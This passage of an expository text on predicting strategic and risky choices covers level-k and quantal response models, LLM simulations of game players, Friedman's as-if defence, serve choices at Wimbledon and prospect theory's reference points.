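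After each round Nagel wrote all the numbers and their average on the blackboard. Across the four sessions, the median choice fell from between 28 and 35 in the first round to between 3 and 10 in the fourth. So the equilibrium was a good guide to the direction of play, though hardly anyone reached it. Bicchieri reports the economist Ken Binmore's distinction between an equilibrium that players deduce before they start and one that they settle into with experience. Nagel's players seem to have been settling into one, without reasoning any more deeply as they went. The most common choice stayed about two steps of reasoning below the previous round's average throughout.

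Guesses in much larger groups have also stayed well above 0. When Richard Thaler ran the game in the *Financial Times* in 1997, the winning number was 13. In Denmark, 19,196 people played over the internet for a prize of 5,000 kroner, and two thirds of the average came to 21.6.

### Reasoning a few steps

Level-k models try to repair the prediction by assuming that people stop reasoning after a few steps. A level-0 player doesn't think about the others at all, and picks a number at random or one that stands out. Either way, level-0 choices average about 50. A level-1 player assumes that everyone else is at level 0 and picks two thirds of 50, or 33.3. A level-2 player assumes that everyone else is at level 1 and picks 22.2, and a level-3 player picks 14.8. In general, if the winner has to be closest to *p* times the average, a player at level *k* picks

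$$50p^k$$

(Strictly, players should allow for the effect of their own number on the average. In a group of 16, that would lower the level-1 choice to 32.6, but Nagel saw no sign that anybody made this correction.)

In Nagel's first rounds, almost half the choices were close to 33 or 22, with few in between, and no more than about 10% were at level 3 or above. The formula also predicts how choices should change when the multiplier isn't two thirds. A level-1 player picks 25 when it is one half and 66.7 when it is four thirds, and Nagel's averages in those games were 27 and 60. The same simple rule accounts for all three games, which is better evidence than the fit in any one of them.

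To predict the average, however, we need to know how many players are at each level, and the theory doesn't specify this, so we have to estimate it from data. A group with 20% at level 0 and 80% at level 1 would average 36.7, as Nagel's players did, but so would a group with 52% at level 0 and 48% at level 2. We can tell these groups apart from their individual choices, but only after people have played.

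The cognitive hierarchy model, which Colin Camerer, Teck-Hua Ho and Juin-Kuan Chong published in 2004, gives players a more realistic view of each other. Each player responds to a mixture of all lower levels instead of only the level just below, but the researcher still has to specify that mixture. If a level-2 player thinks the others are half level 0 and half level 1, she expects an average of 41.7 and picks 27.8.

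Level 0 is an assumption too, and every higher level is defined from it. Wang, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Revisiting the Intra-Team Communication Method to Elicit Level-k Reasoning in Beauty Contests*, using messages in which players explained their reasoning to a teammate. In the averaging game, players' beliefs about level-0 choices matched what level-0 players did. The researchers also tested a variant of the 11–20 game. In the original, which the economists Ayala Arad and Ariel Rubinstein designed to measure levels of reasoning, two players each ask for between 11 and 20 shekels and receive that amount, and a player who asks for exactly one less than the other gets 20 more. The natural starting point is 20, so a level-1 player asks for 19, a level-2 player for 18 and so on. In the variant, beliefs about level 0 didn't match level-0 behaviour, and neither matched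 the usual assumption, so a researcher who relied on that assumption would have misjudged everyone's level.

### Best replies with mistakes

Level-k players are wrong about each other but respond perfectly to what they believe. In quantal response equilibrium, which Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey proposed in 1995, players make mistakes but know how often everyone else makes them. In the usual version, players follow the softmax rule. The probability that player *i* takes action *j* is

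$$p_{ij} = \frac{e^{\lambda \bar{u}_{ij}(p)}}{\sum_k e^{\lambda \bar{u}_{ik}(p)}}$$

Here *ū* is the player's expected payoff from the action, given the probabilities *p* of the others' actions, and λ plays the same role as β did earlier. The probabilities appear on both sides because everyone's choices depend on everyone else's. An equilibrium is a set of probabilities that the formula returns unchanged. As λ grows without limit, the equilibrium approaches a Nash equilibrium.

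Once λ is set, the prediction for the sale is fixed, and it is easy to work out because the buyer moves last. When λ is 1, she has a 73% chance of accepting a price of $2, which gains her $1, and an 88% chance of accepting a price of $1, which gains her $2. The seller can therefore expect $1.46 from asking $2 and $0.88 from asking $1, and he asks the higher price 64% of the time. Multiplying these out gives a 47% chance of a sale at $2, a 32% chance of a sale at $1 and a 21% chance of no sale. If λ is 3, the chance of a sale at $2 rises to 89%.

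Allowing for mistakes can change a prediction a great deal. In the traveller's dilemma, two travellers claim compensation for lost luggage. The airline pays both of them the lower of the two claims, plus a small reward for the lower claimant and minus a small penalty for the higher one. Each traveller wants to undercut the other slightly, so the only Nash equilibrium is for both to claim the minimum. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2005), in *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium*, point out that in some versions of this game the softmax equilibrium puts almost all the probability at the top of the range. They add that in experiments, changing the payoffs often greatly affects people's choices where Nash equilibrium predicts no effect, and that quantal response equilibrium can explain this.

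The two repairs are closely related. In *Heterogeneous quantal response equilibrium and cognitive hierarchies*, Rogers, Palfrey and Camerer present a model in which players can differ in how sharply they respond to payoffs and can underestimate how sharply others do. The cognitive hierarchy model is a special case of this model.

### Errors that fit anything

By 2004 quantal response equilibrium had fitted so many experiments that Camerer, Ho and Chong thought it should replace Nash equilibrium as the standard benchmark. Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2008) concluded in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium* that a good fit in a single game is no evidence for the model without strong assumptions about the errors.

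The softmax rule is what we get if each player adds a random error to the payoff of every action and takes whichever action then looks best, provided that the errors are independent and all come from one particular distribution. McKelvey and Palfrey's general definition allows other distributions. Goeree and colleagues show how much difference this makes with a choice between two options worth 1 and 2. Suppose we want the worse option to win 90% of the time. Let the better option have no error. Let the worse option have an error of +2 with a probability of 90% and −18 with a probability of 10%. The average error is zero, as the definition requires:

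$$0.9 \times 2 - 0.1 \times 18 = 0$$

But nine times out of ten the worse option looks as if it is worth 3, and the player takes it.

Requiring both errors to have the same distribution doesn't help if they can be correlated. Suppose the better option's error is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 20, and the worse option's error is always 2 higher, except that 20 is subtracted from any result above 20. Both errors are then spread evenly over the same range, and subtracting 10 from each would make them average zero, but the worse option still wins 90% of the time.

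The same trick works in any game with a finite number of players and actions. Once we have observed how often the other players take each action, a player's expected payoffs are fixed numbers, like the 1 and 2 above, and we can choose errors that produce whatever that player did. Repeating this for each player makes the observed behaviour an equilibrium. Haile and colleagues prove that this works for any behaviour in which every action has some chance of being chosen, so observing more plays of the same game wouldn't help us test the model.

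Their theorem also limits what we can infer about preferences. If we can't predict anything about behaviour in a game from its payoffs, then observing that behaviour won't help us infer payoffs we don't know. This is worse than partial identification, where the data rule out at least some payoffs.

Haile and colleagues argued that the theory needs further assumptions before anyone can test it, not that it is useless. The softmax version makes strong assumptions. When a player has three actions, two probabilities describe her behaviour, and the softmax rule usually confines them to a curve. But in some games the curve allows almost anything. Researchers had also often estimated a new λ for each version of a game. Those who held the errors fixed got mixed results. A single distribution explained behaviour across versions of the traveller's dilemma, but Camerer, Ho and Chong found that one distribution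 did poorly across the different games they studied.

Goeree and colleagues, who had seen an early draft, replied by putting restrictions directly on behaviour. In what they call a regular quantal response equilibrium:

- every action has some chance of being chosen;
- the probabilities change smoothly as expected payoffs change;
- an action becomes more likely when its own expected payoff rises and the others stay the same;
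- actions with higher expected payoffs are more likely than actions with lower ones.

Behaviour in a single game can violate the last condition. If players choose the worse of two actions 90% of the time, this version of the theory is wrong, whereas the unrestricted version would still fit the data by assuming suitable errors.

Another approach is to assume that the errors stay the same from one game to the next, without saying what distribution they have. Melo, Pogorelskiy and Shum (2019), in *Testing the Quantal Response Hypothesis*, built a statistical test on this idea. For two games with the same actions, it requires that

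$$\sum_j (p'_j - p_j)(\bar{u}'_j - \bar{u}_j) \geq 0$$

where the primes mark the second game. Roughly, players must shift towards actions whose expected payoffs have improved. If an action's expected payoff rises by $1, nothing else changes, and people take it 50% of the time instead of 60%, the sum is −0.1 and the theory fails. So quantal response equilibrium can be refuted, but a refutation might mean only that people make more mistakes in some games than in others.

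### Predicting games that nobody has played yet

Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning*, found that people do. They generated 2,416 games in which each of two players has two actions, and collected 93,460 choices from 4,673 people. Participants never learned how they had done between games, so the results describe how people play a game for the first time. The researchers tested each model on games they had left out when fitting it. As a standard of comparison, they trained a neural network to predict choices directly from the payoffs, without any theory, and measured how much of the network's improvement over random guessing each model achieved:

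| Model | Share of the network's improvement |
|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 22% |
| Level-1 reasoning with softmax mistakes and risk aversion | 82% |
| Level-2 reasoning, with the amount of noise depending on the game | 96% |
| The same, with the mix of levels also depending on the game | 97% |

A model with one step of reasoning, some noise and a dislike of risk therefore recovers most of what a flexible network can predict, using the same settings for every game. Letting the amount of noise vary between games closes most of the remaining gap. A second network works out the noise from each game's payoffs before anyone plays, which avoids the old problem of choosing a new λ for every game. The researchers also simplified this into an index of game complexity and tested it on 500 new games with new participants. As expected, people's choices in the more complex games responded less to differences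 in expected payoff. People also took longer and felt less sure of their choices in these games, although these correlations were weak, at 0.23 and 0.24.

*ElementaryNet* (d'Eon, Murad and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to doubt that neural networks predict well because they have found something about human behaviour that the theories miss, at least for the 366 games it used from 12 earlier studies. The researchers built a network that provably can't both form beliefs about an opponent and respond to those beliefs. On its own, it predicted new games worse than a simple theory with two adjustable numbers. But when they used it only to describe level-0 players, and added one level of players who respond to them, the combined model predicted as well as GameNet, a more opaque network that had been the best predictor. Adding a second or third level made the predictions worse, possibly because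 the model then had enough freedom to fit quirks of the games it was trained on.

Both of these projects fitted their models to hundreds of games much like the ones they were predicting. Manning and Horton (2025), in *General Social Agents*, used only the original 11–20 game, with fewer than 200 choices, to search for a mixture of instructions that made OpenAI's language model GPT-4o answer as people had. Each instruction described a different level of reasoning. They then defined 883,320 new games, picked 1,500 at random, and had 4,500 people play one each. In the average game, the mixture assigned 1.38 times as much probability to people's actions as Nash equilibrium did, and 1.48 times as much as the cognitive hierarchy model did. They had registered the test in advance and built the agents months before they created the games.

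The instructions seem to have worked because they described a way of reasoning. Manning and Horton also told the model to be various historical figures or personality types, or to pick particular numbers. Some mixtures of these prompts matched people's choices in one version of the 11–20 game but failed in others. It is less clear why the cognitive hierarchy model did slightly worse than Nash equilibrium here, when models of the same family had done so much better in Zhu and colleagues' games. Many of the new games had a dominant strategy, meaning an action that is best whatever the other player does. In such games, Nash equilibrium needs no assumptions about other people's reasoning, which may have improved its predictions.

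Using a mixture of reasoning levels also matters. According to *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), a language model with a single set of instructions stays at one level of reasoning throughout a repeated game. Making its answers more random spreads them around that level, so they can look as varied as people's, but it doesn't produce a population in which some players reason further than others.

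Predicting what a particular person will do is harder than predicting what share of a population will do it. *Modeling Human Behavior with Type Vectors Using AI* (2026) estimates each person's type from their choices in some games and uses it to predict their choice in another. The average error was 1.11 times that of a machine-learning model given data on other people's choices in that game. Guessing that the person would do the same as a randomly chosen human gave 1.43 times the error, and guessing at random gave 1.73 times. Knowing how someone plays other games therefore helps a good deal. But the 1.11 figure uses whichever number of dimensions for describing types worked best in each game, and a real forecaster would have to choose that number before seeing the results.

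## Billiard and tennis players: predicting as if people calculated

Few of Nagel's players reasoned their way to the equilibrium, and berry pickers do not solve integrals. Defenders of rational choice models have long answered that this doesn't matter if the models predict well. The economist Milton Friedman gave the best-known version of this as-if defence.

In *The Methodology of Positive Economics*, Friedman (1953) expects that we would predict an expert billiard player's shots very accurately if we assumed that he judges every angle exactly by eye, knows the formulas for the best path of each ball, solves them instantly and hits the ball accordingly. No player does this, and one who is asked how he aims may say that he "just figures it out". Friedman argues that the predictions would still be accurate, because someone who couldn't get much the same results as these calculations would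 give would not be an expert. In the same way, he argues, firms often behave as if they knew all their costs and the demand for their products, and chose whatever gave the highest expected returns.

### Three claims in one argument

Friedman's argument contains three claims, and someone could accept one of them without the others.

Friedman argues that a theory's assumptions need not be realistic. The standard formula for falling bodies assumes a vacuum. A ball dropped from a roof falls through air at a pressure of about 15 pounds per square inch, yet the formula predicts its fall well. It predicts a feather's fall very badly. The pressure alone doesn't show whether 15 is close enough to zero for the formula to work, so a false assumption is not enough to refute a theory. But Friedman also says that a theory must specify where it works. His own hypothesis about firms holds "under a wide range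 of circumstances", so we still have to find out whether it holds for a particular firm.

Another claim is that some process, such as practice for billiard players or competition for firms, brings behaviour close to the optimum without calculation. Friedman suggests that the leaves on a tree are arranged as if each leaf sought as much sunlight as possible and could move wherever it liked. They are presumably arranged this way because leaves grow better in the sun.

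Friedman's boldest claim is that comparing predictions with experience is "the only relevant test" of whether a hypothesis is valid. But knowing the underlying process can help us see where predictions will fail. If we turned a potted tree around, leaves that could move at will would go straight to the sunny side, but a real tree would have to grow new leaves there, which takes much longer. Friedman could rightly reply that this is one more prediction to test, but if we didn't know that the leaves get there by growth, we would have had no reason to expect the as-if hypothesis to fail in this case.

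This is the usual reading of the essay, and the one that matters for Elster's reply. In *Revisiting Friedman's F53*, Hoyningen-Huene (2017) thinks that readers have seriously misunderstood the essay, and offers a different reading based on Friedman's reference to ideal types.

### Elster's reply

Elster (2009), in *Excessive Ambitions*, argues that real people are less sophisticated than economic models assume, and that every attempt to save the models by appealing to as-if rationality fails. Friedman would grant the first point, so Elster needs to explain why it matters. He does so by asking what could justify relying on a model that is wrong about how people think.

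One possible justification is that another mechanism, such as habit or competition, produces the same behaviour as optimisation. It would have to match optimisation in every detail, because the models make detailed predictions. A firm that raises its price when its costs go up is doing roughly what the theory says, but if a model predicts a rise of 3.2%, the mechanism has to produce a rise of 3.2%.

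The other possible justification is predictions so accurate that we would have to accept the model without knowing why it worked. Physicists are in something like this position with quantum mechanics, which predicts some quantities to many decimal places although physicists still disagree about what it says is going on. Elster finds neither a suitable mechanism nor this kind of accuracy in economics. (He doesn't expect behavioural economics to provide the predictions either, as the next section explains.)

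Friedman's own description of his evidence makes it hard to argue that the predictions are that accurate. His main evidence is that economists have used the hypothesis countless times without seeing it contradicted. But he says this evidence is "extremely hard to document", because it is scattered through memoranda and articles on other subjects.

Elster's demand for a mechanism that gets every detail right seems too strict for some purposes. Someone who only wants to know whether a tax will raise prices needs only rough mimicry, and Friedman asked only for approximations good enough for the purpose at hand. But a defence based on rough mimicry supports only rough predictions, so it can't justify the precision that Elster objects to.

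### Does competition select optimisers?

Competition is an attractive mechanism because it doesn't require anyone to think. In Friedman's account, a firm's behaviour can come from habit, chance or anything else. A firm whose behaviour happens to maximise returns prospers and expands, while one whose behaviour doesn't loses resources and survives only if someone outside keeps adding more.

The economist Armen Alchian had made a similar argument in 1950. He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago by roads picked at random, when only one road has petrol stations. An economist who knows which road has petrol can predict where travellers will still be driving, even though they all chose at random. If someone moved the petrol to another road, the pattern of traffic would change even if every traveller kept to the same route.

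Alchian didn't conclude that surviving firms maximise profit. When the future is uncertain, each action has a range of possible profits, and a firm can't choose between these ranges just by aiming to maximise profit. Suppose a safe project earns $1 million, while a risky one is equally likely to earn $3 million or lose $500,000. The risky project earns more on average, at $1.25 million, but a cautious firm may prefer the safe one. Friedman mentions the problem in a footnote and sets it aside as not basic to his argument about method. But we can't use the hypothesis to predict which project a firm will choose unless we know how it weighs risk.

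The economist Sidney Winter objected in the 1960s that market selection works only on behaviour that lasts. If a firm acts at random, doing the right thing this year makes it no more likely to do the right thing next year, so its growth does not spread good decisions. Habits last, but a habit that works well at today's prices may work badly at tomorrow's. Competition can at best favour habits that suited past conditions, while economists often want to predict what firms will do in new ones, such as after a tax change.

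Selection can also be slow. Suppose that optimising firms earn 10% a year on their capital, firms that follow a rule of thumb earn 9%, and both reinvest everything. The ratio of the optimisers' capital to the others' then grows by a factor of 1.10/1.09 each year and takes about 76 years to double. If the rule of thumb earns only 5%, it takes about 15 years. And if the 10% is measured before paying the analysts needed for optimising, and they cost more than 1% of capital a year, the firms that earn 9% without them will grow faster.

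So competition favours optimisers when mistakes are expensive, firms keep their ways of deciding, profits lead to growth, and conditions stay the same for long enough. Even then, it can only favour the best of the firms that exist, which may be far from optimal. The argument is much weaker for consumers and voters, because someone who buys the wrong car, for example, is not forced out of the market as a failing firm is.

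*Rational choice, functional selection and empty black boxes* (2000) raises a more general difficulty, which it credits to Elster. Social scientists often explain a practice by its useful effects, but in most cases there is no obvious mechanism by which those effects would produce the practice. Elster gives the example of tipping. Customers may be able to monitor waiters more efficiently than the owner can, but he doubts that this is why tipping exists. People also tip in foreign cities they don't expect to visit again.

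### A serve to the left or the right

The assumption that people act as if they were rational is more likely to work for professional tennis players than for most firms. The players practise for years, compete for large prizes and face opponents who try to exploit their mistakes. An observer also knows that they are trying to win.

Walker and Wooders (2001), in *Minimax Play at Wimbledon*, treat each point as a small game. The server aims to the receiver's left or right, and the receiver leans one way or the other in anticipation. In their made-up example, the server's chance of winning the point is:

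| | Receiver leans left | Receiver leans right |
|---|---|---|
| Serve to the left | 58% | 79% |
| Serve to the right | 73% | 49% |

A server who always aims left will soon face a receiver who always leans left, so he has to be unpredictable. In equilibrium both players randomise. Suppose that the receiver leans left half the time. Serves to the left then win 68.5% of points and serves to the right only 61%, so the server should aim left every time. But then the receiver should always lean left, which would make it better to serve right. The server has no reason to favour either side only when both give him the same chance of winning. This happens when the receiver leans left two thirds of the time:

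$$\tfrac{2}{3}(0.58)+\tfrac{1}{3}(0.79) = \tfrac{2}{3}(0.73)+\tfrac{1}{3}(0.49) = 0.65$$

By the same reasoning, the server must aim left about 53% of the time to leave the receiver with no reason to favour either side. The theory therefore predicts specific probabilities for both players.

Walker and Wooders couldn't check whether servers aimed left as often as they should, because an observer of a real match can't see which way the receiver is leaning and doesn't know the four numbers in the table. Instead, they tested whether serves to the two sides won equally often. This is a test of the receiver, because if he leans left two thirds of the time, the server wins 65% of points wherever he aims. Even a server who aimed left 90% of the time would pass the test, at least until the receiver adjusted.

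Walker and Wooders used videotapes of ten matches between leading male players, most of them finals of major tournaments. Each match has two servers, and each server alternates between two sides of the court, which gave 40 games to test. They analysed 3,026 first serves, leaving out the 6% aimed at the centre. Servers won 64% of points when they served to the left and 65% when they served to the right. The two rates differed significantly in only one of the 40 games, when Pete Sampras served to Andre Agassi from one side of the court in 1995. Chance alone would produce about two such results.

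Inexperienced players do much worse. Barry O'Neill had 25 pairs of people play a simple card game 105 times for a nickel a round. When Walker and Wooders applied the same test to his data, they found significantly unequal win rates for 10 of the 50 players.

The tennis players matched the theory on average but departed from it in one way. The direction of each serve should be independent of the ones before, or the receiver could use the pattern to guess the next. The players switched between left and right too often, as people usually do when they try to act randomly.

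The test could also have missed sizeable mistakes. If the table were right and receivers in all 40 games had leaned left half the time, serving left would have won 7.5 percentage points more often than serving right. Walker and Wooders calculate that their combined test would have detected this only 58% of the time.

Hsu, Huang and Tang, in a comment also called *Minimax Play at Wimbledon*, collected more matches and again found equal win rates, but no excess switching. *Equilibrium or Simple Rule at Wimbledon?* also used a larger data set, including women and juniors, and its matches passed all of Walker and Wooders's tests. But it warns that the test of win rates may be too weak, and suggests that simple rules could account for many top players' serves. For example, a player might choose the next serve based on where the last ones went and whether they worked. Friedman needs a mechanism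 like this, since a player could follow such a rule without knowing any game theory. It might also explain why players mimic equilibrium play imperfectly.

### Looking at the whole service game

Anderson, Rosen and colleagues (2024) reached a different conclusion in *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis*. They used point-by-point records that volunteers compiled from professional matches, with roughly ten times as many serves for each pair of opponents as Walker and Wooders had. They focused on ten pairings among six men who had each been ranked first in the world, and included serves aimed at the receiver's body.

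A player wins a service game in tennis by taking at least four points and leading by two. Small advantages on each point add up over a game. If a server's chance of winning each point rises from 50% to 55%, his chance of winning the game rises from 50% to 62.3%.

Their other change was to let the result of a serve depend on where the previous two first serves went. Repeating a serve may make it more accurate, for example, or easier to return. Suppose a serve wins 70% of points if it goes to a different side from the last one and 60% if it goes to the same side. A server who chooses sides by tossing a coin will win 65% of points on each side and pass Walker and Wooders's test. But he could win 70% by always alternating sides, until the receiver noticed.

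With this change, Anderson and colleagues rejected equal chances of winning the point for nine of the ten pairings, compared with only two without it. The result therefore depends heavily on the effect of earlier serves, for which the direct evidence is weak. Earlier serves clearly influenced where most players served next, but for eight of the ten pairings the researchers couldn't rule out that they had no effect on who won the point. The researchers suggest that receivers may cancel out the effect by adjusting their position.

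The researchers then calculated the best serve for every score and recent history, assuming that the receiver went on playing as before. These are four of the ten pairings:

| Server and receiver | Games won with actual serves | Games won with the calculated serves |
|---|---|---|
| Federer to Djokovic | 82% | 88% |
| Djokovic to Federer | 78% | 87% |
| Murray to Djokovic | 72% | 87% |
| Nadal to Djokovic | 71% | 92% |

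These gains are probably overestimated, but gains this large would be a serious failure for as-if rationality, because in equilibrium there would be none. The strategy chooses the serve with the highest estimated chance of success, so it tends to favour serves whose estimates are too high by luck. Anderson and colleagues tried to allow for this by testing the strategy on 500 randomly altered versions of the estimates. But those versions were centred on the same estimates they had used to design it, so the test is still biased towards it. Designing the strategy from half of a pair's matches and testing it on the other half would be more convincing.

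The researchers say that the ultimate test would be an experiment with real players, and that receivers would eventually adapt. They also report that a later study of nearly 500,000 serves supported Walker and Wooders's finding of equal win rates, and that higher-ranked players were closer to the theory. Top players seem to have removed the large differences in win rates between serving to one side and the other, but they may be missing opportunities that depend on the score or on recent serves.

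### What the servers must have believed

Because we know what a tennis player wants, we can use his serves to learn what he believes. In the table above, suppose that the receiver leans left 80% of the time. Serves to the right then win about 68% of points and serves to the left about 62%. If the server keeps aiming left, and winning is all he cares about, he must mistakenly think that the receiver leans left no more than two thirds of the time. His choices narrow down his belief but don't identify it exactly.

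We couldn't conclude even that without knowing what the server wants. Perhaps he knows what the receiver is doing but has a sore shoulder, and serving to the left hurts less. A mistaken belief about the receiver or a wish to avoid pain would produce the same serves. Romeo's poison raised the same problem, and tennis avoids it only because we can reasonably assume that players want to win.

*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys methods for inferring preferences from decisions over time, which a later section on bus engines covers. Those methods usually treat the reward as unknown. Chess is one exception, because the reward can be set at 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Anderson and colleagues also set the reward in advance, at 1 for winning the service game and 0 for losing it. They then look for the beliefs about each serve's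 chances that best fit both where the player served and what happened, using a softmax rule to allow for some randomness in his choices.

They still had to assume how far ahead players think. They tried three possibilities, in which the server tries to win each serve, each point or the whole game. The beliefs they infer depend heavily on which one they assume. Rafael Nadal won about 79% of his service games against Roger Federer. If he was planning for the whole game, his serves make sense only if his beliefs implied that he would win just 64%. If he was trying to win one point at a time, the implied figure is 81%, and he no longer looks pessimistic.

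The whole-game version fitted best for only one of the ten pairings. The single-point version fitted best for four and the single-serve version for three. For the other two, a purely statistical description fitted better than all three versions. Anderson and colleagues conclude that the players mainly went wrong by misjudging their own and their opponents' strengths, and that they responded well given those beliefs. This is plausible, but it depends on assumptions about how the players plan as well as on knowing their reward.

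### Where as-if prediction is reasonable

As-if prediction works best when people repeat a task often, get quick and clear feedback, and have a known goal. Billiards has all three. A player sees at once whether the ball went in, and the same shot on the same table gives nearly the same result.

Tennis players also find out quickly who won the point, but they learn little from a single point about whether they served to the better side. To distinguish a 65% chance of winning from a 60% chance with reasonable confidence, a server would need about 750 serves to each side. At the rate in Walker and Wooders's matches, that would take more than nine matches against the same opponent, who would have to keep playing the same way. Even the best players could plausibly go on making mistakes of this size.

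Many economic decisions give people worse feedback than tennis does. A baker who sets the price of bread every week can learn from how much goes unsold. A company deciding whether to merge with a rival may never face such a choice again, and it can't see what would have happened if it had chosen differently. If an as-if model predicts the merger correctly, practice and selection probably aren't the reason.

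Even when as-if prediction works, it doesn't reveal what people want. Friedman's hypothesis predicts where leaves grow, but that doesn't show that leaves want sunlight. An economist who defends a model of people in the same way claims only that they behave as if they had certain preferences and made certain calculations. If the calculations are a convenient fiction, the preferences may be one too, and a good fit to behaviour can't rule that out. We know that professional tennis players want to win because of the rules, the prizes and what they say about their matches. We may know much less about what someone playing billiards in a bar wants. If they miss an easy shot, they could be a poor player trying to win, or a good player trying to lose until somebody offers a bet.

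## Choices between gambles: predicting people with and without a theory of preference

If people don't act as if they had calculated, economists could try to model the mistakes they make. Behavioural economics does this, using findings from psychology. In *Excessive Ambitions*, Elster grants that its models may succeed at retrodiction (accounting for choices people have already made) but sees little promise in them for prediction.

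Behavioural economists have found many ways in which people depart from the rational choice model, and some of these lead to opposite behaviour. If an investor keeps a falling share, we can say she hates to accept a loss, and if she sells it, we can say she panicked. Either explanation may be true, but we only know which one to give once she has acted. Frase (2009), in *Elster on the Social Sciences*, agreed with most of Elster's article but found much of it under-argued, and thought Elster seemed to treat some points as too obvious to need an example.

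Choices between gambles are a good way to test the claim because researchers can set the prizes and probabilities exactly, and because the best-known theory in behavioural economics was designed for these choices.

### One coin toss and three reference points

Suppose that a woman can have $50 for certain, or toss a coin for $100 or nothing. In the usual version of expected utility theory, her choice depends on how much she values ending up with each amount. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's prospect theory, which they published in 1979 and revised in 1992, assumes instead that she compares each amount with a reference point and sees it as a gain or a loss. Each extra dollar of gain or loss matters a little less than the one before. Losses also matter more than gains of the same size, which is called loss aversion. With the numbers that Tversky and Kahneman estimated in 1992, the value of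 a gain of *x* dollars is

$$v(x) = x^{0.88}$$

and a loss of *x* dollars has a value of −2.25 times that.

In this theory, people also multiply these values by weights that are higher than the actual probability when it is small and lower when it is large. On the 1992 estimates, a 5% chance of a gain has a weight of 0.13, so a 5% chance of $100 is worth about $10 to someone whose reference point is zero, twice what it pays on average. A 50% chance has a weight of 0.42 for a gain and 0.45 for a loss.

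If the woman was expecting nothing, her reference point may be $0, and both options can only bring gains. If she was counting on $100, then $50 is a loss of $50. The theory gives these values:

| Reference point | $50 for certain | Coin toss | Predicted choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 31 | 24 | $50 |
| $50 | 0 | −19 | $50 |
| $100 | −70 | −58 | coin toss |

In the middle row, winning the toss would count as a $50 gain, worth 31, and losing it as a $50 loss, worth −70, so loss aversion makes the toss unattractive. In the bottom row, taking the $50 means accepting a certain loss, while the toss gives her an even chance of avoiding any loss. She gambles because a second $50 of loss hurts less than the first.

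She would end up with the same money in all three rows. The prediction changes at a reference point of about $75, so if we know only that she was hoping for between $50 and $100, we can't predict what she will do. This is indeterminacy in Elster's sense, and it comes from a part of the theory meant to make it more realistic.

### What fixes the reference point

An observer who can pick the reference point afterwards can explain either choice, so to predict we need a rule that sets it in advance. The simplest candidate is what the person already has. This works well enough in many experiments because people arrive expecting little and the researchers describe every prize as a gain. It works less well for an employee whose boss has promised her a bonus she hasn't yet received.

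The economists Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin proposed in 2006 that the reference point is what the person recently expected. This seems right for the bonus, but to use it we need to know her expectations. They may depend on what she plans to do, which is what we were trying to predict. For example, if she plans to take the $50, her reference point may be $50, and according to the table she then has good reason to carry out the plan.

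Goals are another possible reference point. Suvorov and van de Ven (2008), in *Goal Setting as a Self-Regulation Mechanism*, model someone who gives too much weight to the present and sets goals to keep herself working. The goal becomes her reference point, so falling short feels like a loss. Because she can only set goals that she will actually keep to, the model determines the reference point instead of leaving the observer to choose it, but the observer has to know how impatient and loss-averse she is. Each of these rules could give a definite prediction in the right circumstances, but a theory that doesn't specify which rule applies will often explain choices it couldn't have predicted.

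### How much of the predictable variation a theory captures

Even if we know the reference point, it is hard to judge a theory's predictions, because people differ. In an experiment in Zurich in 2003, Adrian Bruhin and colleagues asked 179 people to value 25 gambles, each with two possible prizes and no losses. For each gamble, the researchers found the person's certainty equivalent, which is the guaranteed amount that she considers just as good. For a gamble that paid 20 Swiss francs with 95% probability and otherwise nothing, the average answer was 15.16 francs, but individual answers ranged from 1 to 20. Someone who knows only the prizes and probabilities has to make the same prediction for everybody, and will be wrong about most people.

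Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring the Completeness of Economic Models*, therefore measure the share of the predictable variation that a theory captures. They had illustrated the need for this in an earlier version, *Measuring the Completeness of Theories* (2019). Predicting from past returns whether a share will rise or fall with 55% accuracy is impressive, but the same accuracy would be terrible for predicting the movement of the Earth. Completeness compares the theory's average error, *E*, with the errors of a crude baseline and of the best possible prediction from the same information:

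$$\text{completeness} = \frac{E_{\text{baseline}} - E_{\text{theory}}}{E_{\text{baseline}} - E_{\text{best}}}$$

If we measure errors by their squares, the best prediction for a gamble is the average answer, which we can estimate well with enough people. The baseline could be the gamble's average payout, which is 19 francs in the example. A theory that predicted 16 francs would be about 95% complete for this gamble, because its squared distance from the average answer of 15.16 francs is about 5% of the baseline's. It would still be several francs out for a typical person, since the answers have a standard deviation of 4.26 francs. To do better than the average answer, we would need to know something about each person.

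### Whether a theory would have fitted anything

A high score may mean that a theory is right or that it is flexible enough to fit almost any data. In *How Flexible Is That Functional Form?* (final version January 2026), Fudenberg, Gao and Liang separate these explanations by fitting theories to invented data. They generated 1,000 sets of random certainty equivalents for the 25 gambles. Each certainty equivalent had to lie between the gamble's two prizes, and a gamble that was better than another in every respect had to have a higher value. They then fitted the theory to each set as closely as possible. The theory's restrictiveness is its average error divided by the baseline's. A theory that could fit every set perfectly would score 0, and one that fitted no better than the baseline would score 1.

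Selten's measure, by contrast, counts only exact fits. Suppose the data are two numbers between 0 and 1. One theory requires the second number to be higher than the first. Another divides the possible pairs into a fine grid and allows every other cell. Both rule out half the possibilities, so Selten would give them the same area. But nearly everything the grid theory rules out is close to something it allows, so Fudenberg and colleagues give it a restrictiveness of only about 0.02, compared with 0.30 for the other theory.

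In their version of prospect theory, a gain of *z* has a value of *z*^α, and a probability *p* has the weight

$$w(p) = \frac{\delta p^\gamma}{\delta p^\gamma + (1-p)^\gamma}$$

The number γ controls how much people overweight small probabilities and underweight large ones, while δ raises or lowers all the weights together. Setting both to 1 gives expected utility theory, leaving only α to adjust. An earlier manuscript of the paper, *Measuring Restrictiveness*, lists the scores for each combination:

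| Theory | Numbers to adjust | Completeness | Restrictiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | α | 25% | 0.91 |
| Prospect theory, γ only | γ | 71% | 0.59 |
| Prospect theory without δ | α, γ | 95% | 0.51 |
| Prospect theory without α | δ, γ | 95% | 0.37 |
| Full prospect theory | α, δ, γ | 95% | 0.28 |

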